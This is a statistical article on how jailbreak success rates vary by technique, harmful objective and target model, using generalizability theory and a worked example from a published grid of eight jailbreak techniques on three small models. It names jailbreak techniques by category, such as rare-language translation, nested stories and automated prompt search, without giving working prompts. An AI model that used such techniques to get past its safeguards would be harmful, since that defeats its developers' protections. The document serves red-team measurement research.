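# How much jailbreak success depends on the technique, the objective, the model and their interactions

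## What an attack success rate averages over

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with, say, fraud or weapons, and often put filters around the models. Red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, try jailbreaks against these safeguards and usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of tries that worked. Researchers and developers cite ASRs as evidence that one model is safer than another, or that a new jailbreak is stronger than an old one.

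An attack success rate varies because some techniques work better than others, models answer some harmful requests more readily than others, and some models have weaker safeguards. Particular combinations of technique, request and model can also succeed much more or less often than these separate effects would suggest. Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, can estimate how much of the variation in success comes from each of these sources. A red team can use the estimates to decide whether to put its effort into more techniques, more kinds of request, or more models.

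### One attempt

An attempt begins with an objective, the harmful request that the attacker wants answered. (Papers also call it a behavior, a goal, a base prompt or a seed prompt.) The attacker then applies a technique, a general way to disguise or rewrite the request or to search for a wording that works. Examples include role play and translation into a language that is rare in the training data. The resulting prompt goes to a model, which here means the whole target system, including its safeguards and settings. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides whether the response counts as a success.

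Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write this chain in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack instance is a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt P′. The target system L answers P′ with a response R, and the judge J compares R with the original P and returns 1 or 0. Leaving P unchanged also counts as a transformation, so the plain request is treated as a technique too. L includes settings, such as the developer's standing instructions and the amount of randomness in its choice of words, and changing them can change the result even when the underlying model is the same.

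A technique such as role play covers many possible prompts, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn that a published ASR may reflect only one configuration of an attack. Their benchmark, which comes from the AI benchmarking organization MLCommons, also classifies objectives and techniques separately. Hazard categories describe the harm a response could do, and attack categories describe the mechanism for getting that response. Any mechanism can be aimed at any hazard, so a tester can try every technique with every objective on every model. Grids of this kind give the cleanest decompositions of ASR.

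The attacker doesn't control the judge, but the choice of judge can determine how well a technique scores. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight techniques under several judges. Translation into rare languages ranked first when the judge was a rule that checked for refusal phrases, and last when a language model scored how specific and convincing the responses were.

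### From verdicts to a rate

An ASR is an average of these ones and zeros, but papers differ in what they average over. Nguyen and colleagues average over objectives, counting an objective as a success if at least one response to it passes the judge, while Maple and colleagues average over responses. If the attacker gets ten tries at each objective, the first figure can be far higher than the second for the same technique and model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, calls the term "attack success rate" misleading because readers tend to take it as the share of attacks that succeed, when it is often the share of objectives met.

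Most people who quote an ASR want to generalize beyond the attempts that were actually made. Chouldechova and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a team whose new jailbreak scores 0.65 on some system while an older one scores 0.40. The difference accurately describes the attempts in the experiment, but concluding that the new jailbreak is superior means generalizing beyond them, as a drug trial does to patients outside the trial. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, which is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which population of objectives is of interest, and what the attacker may do. They argue that jailbreak studies commonly make comparisons as invalid as comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, and that confidence intervals don't fix the problem.

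Even a carefully built average can hide large differences between models. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 264 objectives and eleven attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The mean gap was about 21 points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. If each model counts equally, the mean gap for the larger five is roughly zero, so the overall gap of 7.57 points is not close to the mean for either group.

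### Two models with the same rate

In this invented example of what an average can hide, a red team tries two techniques and two objectives on two models, with ten attempts at each combination. Each cell gives the number of successes.

| | Role play, fraud request | Role play, weapons request | Translation, fraud request | Translation, weapons request | ASR (share of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
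| Model A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Model B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Models A and B have the same ASR but are vulnerable to different techniques. Role play succeeds in 80% of attempts on model A and 40% on model B. Translation succeeds in 20% of attempts on model A and 60% on model B.

A main effect is the average difference that one source makes across everything else in the grid. In this table, the model has no main effect. The technique has a modest one, since role play succeeds in 60% of attempts and translation in 40%. The objective has the largest, as the fraud request succeeds in 70% of attempts and the weapons request in 30%.

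An interaction is the difference between a combination's actual success rate and the rate predicted from the main effects. Role play beats translation by 60 points on model A but loses by 20 on model B, which is a large interaction between technique and model. Without that interaction, role play would beat translation by 20 points on both models. The objective doesn't interact with technique or model, because the fraud request is 40 points easier with every combination of the two. Real data are unlikely to be this tidy. One developer may have trained its model especially hard against weapons requests, or translation may garble a technical request more than a simple one. Chance also affects the results, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

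The distinction matters when ranking models. Suppose the red team adds two more techniques that behave just like role play. Model A's ASR rises to 65% and model B's falls to 45%, so A now looks clearly less safe, although neither model has changed. If the two additions had behaved like translation, the figures would have been 35% and 55%, and B would have looked less safe. Switching to harder objectives would have lowered both rates equally and left the models tied. In this example, then, the biggest main effect, that of the objective, doesn't affect the ranking, while the interaction between technique and model can reverse it. The objective's main effect still matters for measuring the rate itself, for instance to check whether a model stays below an agreed limit.

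### Three questions for one set of data

People use this kind of data to answer three questions, and the same variation can be signal for one question and error for another.

In a test of whether model A is safer than model B, the model is the object of measurement (the thing that gets the score), and techniques and objectives are facets (conditions of the test that could have been different). The main threat to the comparison is interactions that involve the model, because they make the result depend on which techniques and objectives the red team happened to choose.

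When the question is whether technique X is stronger than technique Y, the technique becomes the object of measurement and the models become a facet. In the invented table, role play leads translation by 20 points overall, but the lead comes entirely from model A. A tester who had only model B would have reported that translation was stronger.

People who ask either of the other two questions usually also want to know whether the result would hold for techniques and objectives that nobody tested. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws a related distinction for ordinary AI benchmarks in AI 800-3. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar ones. NIST finds that evaluators need different methods to quantify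 the uncertainty of each. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, asks whether a ranking of systems would persist under new tasks. It concludes that reliability depends on what is being measured, the range of conditions the result is meant to generalize to and the design of the evaluation, rather than on the benchmark alone.

It seems easier to justify generalizing a jailbreak success rate to untested objectives than to untested techniques. A developer can write a usage policy and draw requests from it. Nobody has a list of all techniques, and attackers keep inventing new ones, so there is no way to check from the data whether a dozen published techniques are a fair sample of future ones. Objectives also need to be chosen carefully. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve screening models,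 then favored those that most of the models had handled safely. This is a sensible way to find requests on which a jailbreak could make a difference, but, as they acknowledge, it does not give a random sample of requests for each hazard.

### Where generalizability theory comes from

Test designers met this problem long before language models existed. A pupil's mark for an essay depends on the pupil, the topic, the day and the person marking it. Classical test theory splits an observed score into a true score and a single error term, so an examiner who finds the marks unreliable cannot tell whether to hire more markers or set more essays. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on an alternative, generalizability theory, in 1963. According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers date the theory from a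 1972 monograph by the same three and Harinder Nanda, which grew mainly out of their work in the 1960s. Many see the theory as an extension or "liberalization" of classical test theory (*Educational Measurement*, 2026).

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) gives an example from psychiatry of why it helps to separate sources of variation. Two interviewers each spoke to the same twenty disaster survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had an estimated variance of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer had a variance of 1.82, because the two interviewers got inconsistent information from the same people. Differences in the raters' general severity contributed only 0.21. A researcher with money for one more member of staff should therefore hire an interviewer rather than a rater, which a single figure for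 total error would not have shown.

The tester wants to measure a person's universe score, the theory's term for their average over all the observations the decision maker would have accepted as equally good. In a jailbreak test, the model corresponds to the pupil, the techniques and objectives to the essay topics, and the judge to the marker. A model's universe score would be its average over every technique and objective the red team would have been content to use.

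None of this establishes that the score measures the right thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that applies the theory to language models that rate language learners, points out that such a study provides evidence only for generalization. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical criterion that counts a response as a success if it contains the word "hibiscus". An ASR based on it could be perfectly stable across techniques, objectives and models but would provide no information about safety.

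### What researchers have crossed so far

An ideal study would try every technique on every objective against every model, several times over, and report how much of the variance in success comes from each factor and each combination of factors. As of early December 2026, no published generalizability study of jailbreaks appears to have done this. The evidence therefore comes from studies that test only part of this design, and much of it is from small or older open-weight models.

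The MLCommons benchmark comes closest in scale. Maple and colleagues describe it as a "design study" in the sense of generalizability theory, a first run that estimates how much variance each element contributes. (The theory's term for such a run is a generalizability study; a decision study comes afterwards and uses the estimates to plan the next test.) But they publish no variance components. They also withhold which attacks were paired with which objectives and how each model fared against each attack, to limit misuse and to stop developers from tuning models to the test. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate the components themselves.

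Nguyen and colleagues tested every combination of their eight techniques, 50 objectives and three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). Their main results average over the objectives and give one success rate for each pairing of technique and model. These rates can help estimate how much success depends on the technique, the model and their interaction, but not how much it depends on the objective.

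Other studies fill part of this gap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) fits a statistical model to attacks on many objectives under different defenses, to separate how hard an objective is from what the defenses have in common. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) and *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) use human raters and regressions that give each prompt and each rater its own offset. These regressions can show how much prompts differ, but each prompt combines an objective with a technique, so its offset is hard to attribute to either.

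One study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), applies generalizability theory to AI safety scores, though it doesn't include jailbreak techniques. It tests five models on every combination of four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work. The study estimates how well the ranking of the models would hold up under other benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly. The estimate is 0.251, but with only five models the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from worthless to very good.

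## The statistical model: facets, variance components and coefficients

A coefficient such as the 0.251 for safety scores comes from a statistical model that splits each score into parts and estimates how much each part varies.

### Seven sources of variation

Suppose a red team tries every technique on every objective against every model, once each. Let X(m,t,o) be the outcome when model m faces objective o under technique t, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The statistical model is

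X(m,t,o) = μ + ν(m) + ν(t) + ν(o) + ν(mt) + ν(mo) + ν(to) + ν(mto,e)

The grand mean μ is the success rate over all the models, techniques and objectives of interest. The ν terms with one letter are the main effects and those with two are the interactions, so ν(mt) is technique t's average on model m minus μ, ν(m) and ν(t). Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives the same equation for people, essay topics and raters. (NCME is the National Council on Measurement in Education.)

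The theory treats the effects as uncorrelated, so their seven variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance of the outcomes. The calculations below use the invented values in the last column of the table, which are for a test with an overall success rate of 30%.

| Component | What a large value means for jailbreaks | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(m) | Some models give in more often than others, averaged over techniques and objectives | 0.020 |
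| σ²(t) | Some techniques work better than others across models and objectives | 0.010 |
| σ²(o) | Models answer some harmful requests more readily than others, whatever the technique | 0.030 |
| σ²(mt) | Models are weak to different techniques, so the safest model under one technique may not be the safest under another | 0.020 |
| σ²(mo) | Models guard against different requests, for instance because one developer trained harder against weapons requests | 0.010 |
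| σ²(to) | Some techniques suit some requests, for instance because translation garbles technical ones | 0.010 |
| σ²(mto,e) | Particular triples of model, technique and objective behave unexpectedly, or the outcome would change on a second try | 0.110 |

The invented values add up to 0.21, the variance of a yes/no outcome that is "yes" 30% of the time (0.3 × 0.7).

The last component combines the three-way interaction with random error (the "e" stands for error). If each combination gets only one attempt, no analysis can separate the two. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) faced the same problem with 350,000 scores that language-model judges gave to AI systems, and collected three scores for each combination to separate the two.

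### Estimating the components from a full grid

If the grid is complete, an analyst can estimate the components from mean squares, the quantities used in an ordinary analysis of variance. To get the mean square for models, MS(m), the analyst squares the distance between each model's average and the grand mean, adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by the number of outcomes behind each average, and divides by the number of models minus one. The analyst calculates the mean squares for interactions similarly, from what remains after subtracting the main effects.

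MS(m) is not yet an estimate of σ²(m). Model averages differ partly because the models differ in general, and partly because of the particular techniques and objectives in the grid. With nₜ techniques and nₒ objectives, the expected value of MS(m) is

σ²(mto,e) + nₒσ²(mt) + nₜσ²(mo) + nₜnₒσ²(m)

The mean squares for the interactions contain the same unwanted terms, so subtraction removes them:

σ²(m) = [MS(m) − MS(mt) − MS(mo) + MS(mto)] / (nₜnₒ)

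σ²(mt) = [MS(mt) − MS(mto)] / nₒ

σ²(mto,e) = MS(mto)

Swapping the letters gives the formulas for the other four components. In one of Brennan's exercises, 100 people write five essays each and six raters mark them all. Putting the mean squares into the top formula gives a variance between people of (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16) / 30, or 0.15.

In a small grid, the estimate of a variance can be negative, even though a variance cannot. This happens in the invented grid of models A and B, which both had a 50% success rate but were weak to different techniques. With the success rate in each cell as the outcome, MS(m) is 0 because the models tie, MS(mt) is 0.32, and MS(mo) and MS(mto) are 0. The estimate of σ²(mt) is then 0.16, and the estimate of σ²(m) is (0 − 0.32) / 4, or −0.08. With so strong an interaction, two models' averages over two randomly chosen techniques should differ somewhat even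 if the models were equally safe overall. The formula subtracts this expected variation from the observed variation between the models, which is zero here, so the estimate is negative.

Analysts usually replace a negative variance estimate with zero, which seems harmless when the estimate is slightly negative. A large negative value is a warning that the grid is too small or that the statistical model doesn't fit. A grid of two models and two techniques, for example, is too small to show how much models differ in general.

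### When cells are missing

The formulas above assume the same number of outcomes in every cell, but jailbreak grids often have gaps. Some techniques need access to a model's weights, so nobody outside the developer can run them on a closed model, and expensive techniques may exhaust the budget before researchers have tried them on every target.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) does not make that assumption. It finds the variance components that make the observed data most probable, after allowing for the averages estimated from the same data. It is usually applied to a mixed model, a regression in which some effects are fixed numbers and others are random draws from a distribution whose variance the analyst wants to know. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the tutorial on language models as raters, REML and mean squares agreed to three decimals on complete data. Deleting 3% of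 the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

Gaps in jailbreak data are seldom random. If a team runs its most resource-intensive techniques only on models that resisted the less intensive ones, the estimates depend on assumptions about how those techniques would have done on the other models.

A Bayesian mixed model adds a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and returns a range of values for each component instead of a single best guess. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software from the UK AI Security Institute for analyzing AI evaluations this way, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The software uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a group with little data toward the average of similar groups. *Same Model, Different Weakness* uses the Bayesian approach to study jailbreak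 success, with 363 prompts and 18 raters.

According to the slides of NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), mean squares, likelihood and Bayesian methods usually give very similar results unless some variance estimates are negative. A Bayesian model cannot return a negative variance, but in such cases the prior may largely determine the estimate.

A prior also cannot replace missing connections in the data, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns about sparse leaderboards. Suppose one team tests models A and B with role play, and another tests models C and D with translation and different objectives. The two datasets share no model, technique or objective, so any software estimate of whether A is safer than C depends on the prior.

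### Coefficients with the model as the object

A red team normally averages over many attempts, and averaging shrinks error. The rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions that the average covers. When every model faces the same nₜ techniques and nₒ objectives, the error in comparing models has the variance

σ²(δ) = σ²(mt)/nₜ + σ²(mo)/nₒ + σ²(mto,e)/(nₜnₒ)

The main effects of technique and objective are absent because a hard objective lowers every model's rate equally. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the models' averages that reflects lasting differences between them:

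Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

It equals the squared correlation between the scores the models got and their universe scores.

With the invented components, five techniques and 20 objectives, σ²(δ) is 0.0040 + 0.0005 + 0.0011, or 0.0056, and the coefficient is 0.020 / 0.0256, or 0.78. The residual is by far the largest of the seven components, but averaging over 100 combinations removes most of it. Most of the remaining error comes from the interaction between model and technique, which is divided only by the number of techniques, five, so adding objectives would not reduce it.

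Educational testing has the same difficulty. A person's score on a performance test depends heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score requires many tasks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes this large interaction between person and task as generalizability theory's most important empirical finding about performance tests.

The generalizability coefficient is only about comparisons. When the success rate itself matters, the main effects of technique and objective count as error too, so the dependability coefficient, Φ, uses a larger error variance:

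σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/nₜ + σ²(o)/nₒ + σ²(to)/(nₜnₒ)

Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)]

In the invented test the three extra terms add 0.0036, which brings Φ down to 0.68.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows that agreement between repeated ratings can overstate reliability. The study simulated 120 pieces of writing by language learners and had three language models rate each piece five times with each of four wordings of the instructions, for 7,200 ratings in all. Here the writing is the object of measurement, and the models are raters. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard index of agreement. But the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74, and Φ was 0.67, because another model or wording would have given different scores. Five repeats raised the coefficient to 0.78, whereas four ratings spread over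 two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

The tutorial's simulated raters were also all built to favor longer texts. This bias did not show up in any of the reliability figures, because the raters shared it and the analysis counted it as real variation between texts. A jailbreak judge that mistakes long answers for harmful ones could inflate the variance between models in the same way.

### Coefficients with the technique as the object

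To ask which technique is strongest, keep the seven components and exchange the roles of model and technique. With nₘ models, the generalizability coefficient becomes

Eρ² = σ²(t) / [σ²(t) + σ²(mt)/nₘ + σ²(to)/nₒ + σ²(mto,e)/(nₘnₒ)]

The main effect of the model drops out because every technique is tested on the same models. The interaction between model and technique still counts as error, but its contribution now shrinks as the number of models grows. With the invented variance components, three models and 20 objectives, the coefficient is 0.010 / 0.019, or 0.53. The ranking of techniques in a paper that tests them on three models can therefore be much less reliable than the ranking of models in a paper that tests them under five techniques, even if both papers sample from the same populations.

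The object of measurement can also be a combination, such as a model and its scaffold (the software that runs it). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* calculated coefficients for AI agents on 22 benchmarks. They ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems of model and scaffold. A good match between model and scaffold is signal for someone choosing a system to deploy, but error for someone comparing the models alone. Jailbreak testers similarly have to choose whether to measure a model alone or together with its input and output filters.

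### Fixed and random facets

The formulas so far treat techniques and objectives as random facets, whose tested levels stand for a larger set. Suppose instead that the red team cares only about the five techniques it tested. The technique facet is then fixed, and a model's universe score is its average over exactly those five. If a model is unusually weak to one of them, that weakness is part of what the team wants to measure. The model-by-technique component moves from error to signal:

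Eρ² = [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/nₜ] / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)/nₜ + σ²(mo)/nₒ + σ²(mto,e)/(nₜnₒ)]

For the invented test this gives 0.024 / 0.0256, or 0.94. The coefficient rose from 0.78 on the same data only because the claim became narrower. In Brennan's essay example, fixing the essay topics raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The ranking of writers then holds for those topics, but Brennan notes that an investigator could no longer say what would happen with different ones.

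Fixing a facet can never lower the generalizability coefficient. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), a study of 889 datasets, treats test questions as fixed throughout and acknowledges that its figures may be optimistic for readers who want to generalize to other questions. At least one facet must be random because, as Brennan points out, the error would be zero by definition if every facet were fixed. In a jailbreak test with fixed techniques and objectives, an analyst would still have to treat repeated attempts as random.

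*New Report*, NIST's announcement of AI 800-3, describes the agency's comparison of 22 frontier language models on three ordinary benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly when the analysis treated the questions as fixed, but not when it treated them as random.

Deciding which facets of a jailbreak study to treat as random takes judgment. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers choose models deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of models. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, doesn't treat its judges or simulated users as samples, because the researchers picked them as defensible choices. It allows for generalizability theory where someone can define the larger set of judges or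 users to generalize to.

Since nobody can list all techniques, a coefficient that treats techniques as random can only estimate how well the ranking would hold if future techniques resembled the tested ones. Treating techniques as fixed avoids that assumption but gives no information about new attacks. Reporting both coefficients seems sensible, since a large gap between them means the ranking depends heavily on the choice of techniques.

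### Nested objectives and single techniques

In a crossed design every objective meets every technique. Some suites instead write objectives for one technique only, for instance fraud requests for role play and chemistry questions for translation. Objectives are then nested within techniques, which statisticians write as o:t. If the chemistry questions rarely succeed, the data cannot show whether they are hard in themselves or only hard to translate. The seven components collapse into five. The components for model, technique and their interaction remain, and the other four merge in pairs:

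σ²(o:t) = σ²(o) + σ²(to)

σ²(mo:t) = σ²(mo) + σ²(mto,e)

Nesting can slightly improve a ranking of models, because a suite with 20 separate objectives for each of five techniques covers 100 objectives instead of 20. In the invented test, the coefficient rises from 0.78 to 0.79, and Φ from 0.68 to 0.72. Nesting worsens a ranking of techniques, because differences in difficulty between the sets of objectives no longer cancel. With three models, the coefficient falls from 0.53 to 0.48.

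An analyst can use crossed data to predict how a nested suite would perform, but not the reverse, because nested data don't separate all the components that the prediction needs. Brennan therefore recommends a fully crossed design for the study that estimates the components.

A suite with only one technique has a more serious problem, which Brennan (2017) calls "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. If every prompt uses role play, a model that is weak in general looks the same as one that is weak specifically to role play, so the apparent variance between models is σ²(m) + σ²(mt). With the invented components and 20 objectives, an analyst who overlooks this would report a coefficient of 0.040 / 0.046, or 0.87. The correct figure for generalizing to other techniques is 0.020 / 0.046, or 0.43.

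Averaging the coefficients from several such studies, each with a different single technique, would repeat the mistake. To separate the two components, researchers must test at least some of the models with two or more techniques. A plain request also counts as a technique, so a safety benchmark made up only of plain requests has the same limitation when used to predict which model will resist jailbreaks.

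### Yes/no outcomes and the logit scale

Applying the seven-part equation directly to ones and zeros has the advantage of giving results on the scale of success rates, which people already report. But the equation fits such data imperfectly, because its effects can add up to a predicted success rate below 0 or above 1, and because the amount of chance variation differs from cell to cell. An attempt with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%.

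The common alternative is the logit scale, which replaces a probability p with the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A probability of 0.50 is 0 logits, 0.88 is about 2 and 0.05 is about −3. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added without producing probabilities below 0 or above 1. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) puts the effects on this scale and treats each outcome as a weighted coin toss. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full text of AI 800-3, demonstrates GLMMs for AI benchmarks. NIST finds that a well-specified GLMM often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions.

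To speak of shares of variance on the logit scale, an analyst needs a value for the residual. The usual approach imagines a hidden score behind each attempt. The score is the sum of the logit effects plus a random draw from the standard logistic distribution, and the attempt succeeds if the total is above zero. The draw has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. With one attempt per combination, technique's share of the variance is therefore

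σ²(t) / [σ²(m) + σ²(t) + σ²(o) + σ²(mt) + σ²(mo) + σ²(to) + 3.29]

With repeated attempts, the three-way interaction can have its own component in addition to the 3.29.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* gives an example from GPT-4o and other models that accept images. Its random effects have a variance of 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for human raters. Adding the residual variance of 3.29 gives a total of 7.39, so prompts account for about 50% and raters for about 6%. These are shares of the variance that remains after the regression accounts for the average effects of the model, attack strategy, topic and other features, not shares of all variation.

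The figure of 3.29 is a convention that sets the unit of the scale, not an estimate from the data. It also makes logit shares hard to compare with shares on the probability scale. Messing analyzed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, on both scales. Differences between questions within a subject contributed about the same on each, 72.2% and 71.4%, but prompt wording contributed 2.7% on the probability scale and 6.1% on the logit scale.

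### Interactions that exist on one scale only

Suppose a technique adds exactly 2 logits to any model's vulnerability.

| | Without the technique | With the technique | Change in logits | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant model | −3 logits (0.05) | −1 logit (0.27) | +2 | +22 points |
| Weak model | 0 logits (0.50) | 2 logits (0.88) | +2 | +38 points |

The technique helps equally on both models on the logit scale, so model and technique do not interact there, but on the probability scale they have an interaction of 16 points. An interaction can also appear only on the logit scale. If a technique raises the jailbreak success rate from 5% to 25% on one model and from 50% to 70% on another, the gain is 20 points for both, but about 1.8 logits for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

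A large interaction between model and technique may only reflect the models' different baseline success rates. Lee and Harris (2025) similarly warn in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that, for test scores in general, a nonlinear change of scale can lead to markedly different results.

Rescaling that keeps higher probabilities above lower ones cannot remove an interaction in which the ranking of techniques changes between models. In the grid of models A and B, for example, role play was more successful than translation on model A and less successful on model B, for both objectives. A change in ranking is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than a large interaction component alone.

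The choice of scale can change which model looks safer. Suppose one technique succeeds against model C 1% of the time and another succeeds 90% of the time, while both succeed against model D 40% of the time. Model D looks safer on the probability scale, because the average success rate is 40% against it and 45.5% against model C. Model C looks safer on the logit scale, where its average is −1.2 and model D's is −0.4. A red team that reports success rates together with a coefficient from a logit model should make clear that the coefficient applies to the logit-scale ranking, not the ranking by success rate. The probability scale seems more natural for decisions that depend on how many attacks will succeed. The logit scale is better suited to asking whether a technique works equally well on models with different baseline success rates.

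### Where the estimates are weak

A facet's variance is hard to estimate precisely when the facet has few levels. In the simulated tutorial, the estimated variance in average severity between the three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, whose upper end is more than fifty times the estimate. For the 120 pieces of writing, the estimate was 1.089 and the interval, from 0.845 to 1.456, was far narrower in proportion. The tutorial suggests adding levels where that is easy, considering Bayesian estimation, or treating a small facet as fixed and limiting the claim to the levels tested. Many jailbreak papers test only three to five models, so their estimates of σ²(m) have the same problem.

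Every coefficient for ranking models includes σ²(m), the variance between models. Anand had 42 systems, and the uncertainty in this variance was still larger than the estimate. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect between two systems, about 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)), which does not involve σ²(m). In the invented jailbreak test with five random techniques, this difference is about 21 percentage points, which most readers would probably find easier to use than a coefficient of 0.78. Calculating it still requires a good estimate of σ²(mt), which is hard to get from a handful of models and techniques.

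Success rates near 0 or 1 cause problems on both scales. If every model refuses almost everything, all seven components are close to zero on the probability scale, and their ratios become unstable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.60 for one safety measure, below the 0.80 it considers adequate for decisions about individual models. The coefficient was low because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left little variance between them to detect, and not because the raters disagreed unusually often. A low coefficient in that situation may mean only that the models are about equally safe on that test.

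On the logit scale, the problem is that the data contain too little information to tell low success rates apart. Jailbreaks succeed about 0.7% of the time against a model at −5 logits and about 0.03% of the time against a model at −8. In 100 attempts, a tester would most likely see no successes against the −8 model and none or one against the −5 model, so the data can hardly distinguish the two, although they are 3 logits apart. A cell with no successes has an observed logit of minus infinity, and a cell with only successes has one of plus infinity. The grid of models A and B has one of each. A mixed model avoids infinite estimates by pulling such cells toward the others, but the size of the adjustment depends on its assumptions, or on the prior if it is Bayesian. To learn much about interactions in well-defended models, a red team would need many more attempts or stronger techniques.

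### Item response theory

Item response theory, the other main approach in modern testing, also uses the logit scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the logit of the probability of a correct answer is the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In a jailbreak version, the logit of the probability of success would be the sum of the model's vulnerability, the technique's strength and the objective's ease. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that its mixed models are a type of Rasch model with several facets and random items.

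The two approaches differ mainly in their uses. Item response theory estimates a value for each question, which helps find a faulty objective or a redundant technique. Generalizability theory estimates how much such values vary, and so how many objectives or techniques a test needs. Lee and Harris explain that item response theory in effect treats the test form as fixed, so its reliability coefficients should be higher than those from generalizability theory, all else being equal. A logistic mixed model can serve both purposes. Eckes describes work by Choi and Wilson that uses such a model to estimate variance components and generalizability coefficients while keeping the focus on individual responses.

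## A worked decomposition: eight techniques on three models

A grid with one success rate for each pairing of technique and model is enough to split the variation in success among the technique, the model and their interaction. Nguyen and colleagues published such a grid in October 2026 but reported no variance components, so the decomposition below is a new calculation from their success rates.

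### The grid

The three targets, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, are small open-weight models. Each was tested on the same 50-request subset of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates from this subset.

Four of the eight techniques use a fixed kind of disguise: translation into rare languages, a story within a story, a series of examples in which harmful questions get answers, and persuasive wording. Two are automated searches, one of which looks for a string of characters to add to the request, while the other uses a genetic algorithm to evolve prompts. The remaining two are refinement, in which a second model repeatedly revises the prompt based on the target's replies, and rewriting, in which the target model rephrases the request.

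For the main calculation, Qwen3-30B, a larger relative of one of the targets, judged the responses using the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a published scoring guide for jailbreaks. It decided whether each response was a refusal and rated how specific and how convincing the response was, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. For other responses, the guide rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The study counts a score above 0.5 as a success, so the two original ratings must total more than 6. If a technique produced several responses to an objective, the best one counted.

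| Technique | Target responses per objective | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 2% | 6% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Nested story | 1 | 30% | 32% | 50% | 37.3% |
| Examples | 1 | 0% | 44% | 2% | 15.3% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 22% | 100% | 36% | 52.7% |
| Refinement | up to 9 | 8% | 34% | 20% | 20.7% |
| Character search | 1, after a search | 18% | 34% | 28% | 26.7% |
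| Genetic search | 1, after a search | 0% | 64% | 46% | 36.7% |
| Rewriting | up to 25 | 0% | 64% | 4% | 22.7% |
| Mean | | 10.0% | 47.25% | 23.25% | 26.8% |

The study also sent each request unchanged. The table omits those results because the aim here is to compare jailbreaks with one another.

### From success rates to components

Let Y(m,t) be the success rate of technique t on model m, as a proportion. The seven-part equation for single attempts shrinks to

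Y(m,t) = μ + ν(m) + ν(t) + ν(mt,e)

The objective has disappeared because every rate already averages over the same 50 objectives. The last term again combines the interaction with random error.

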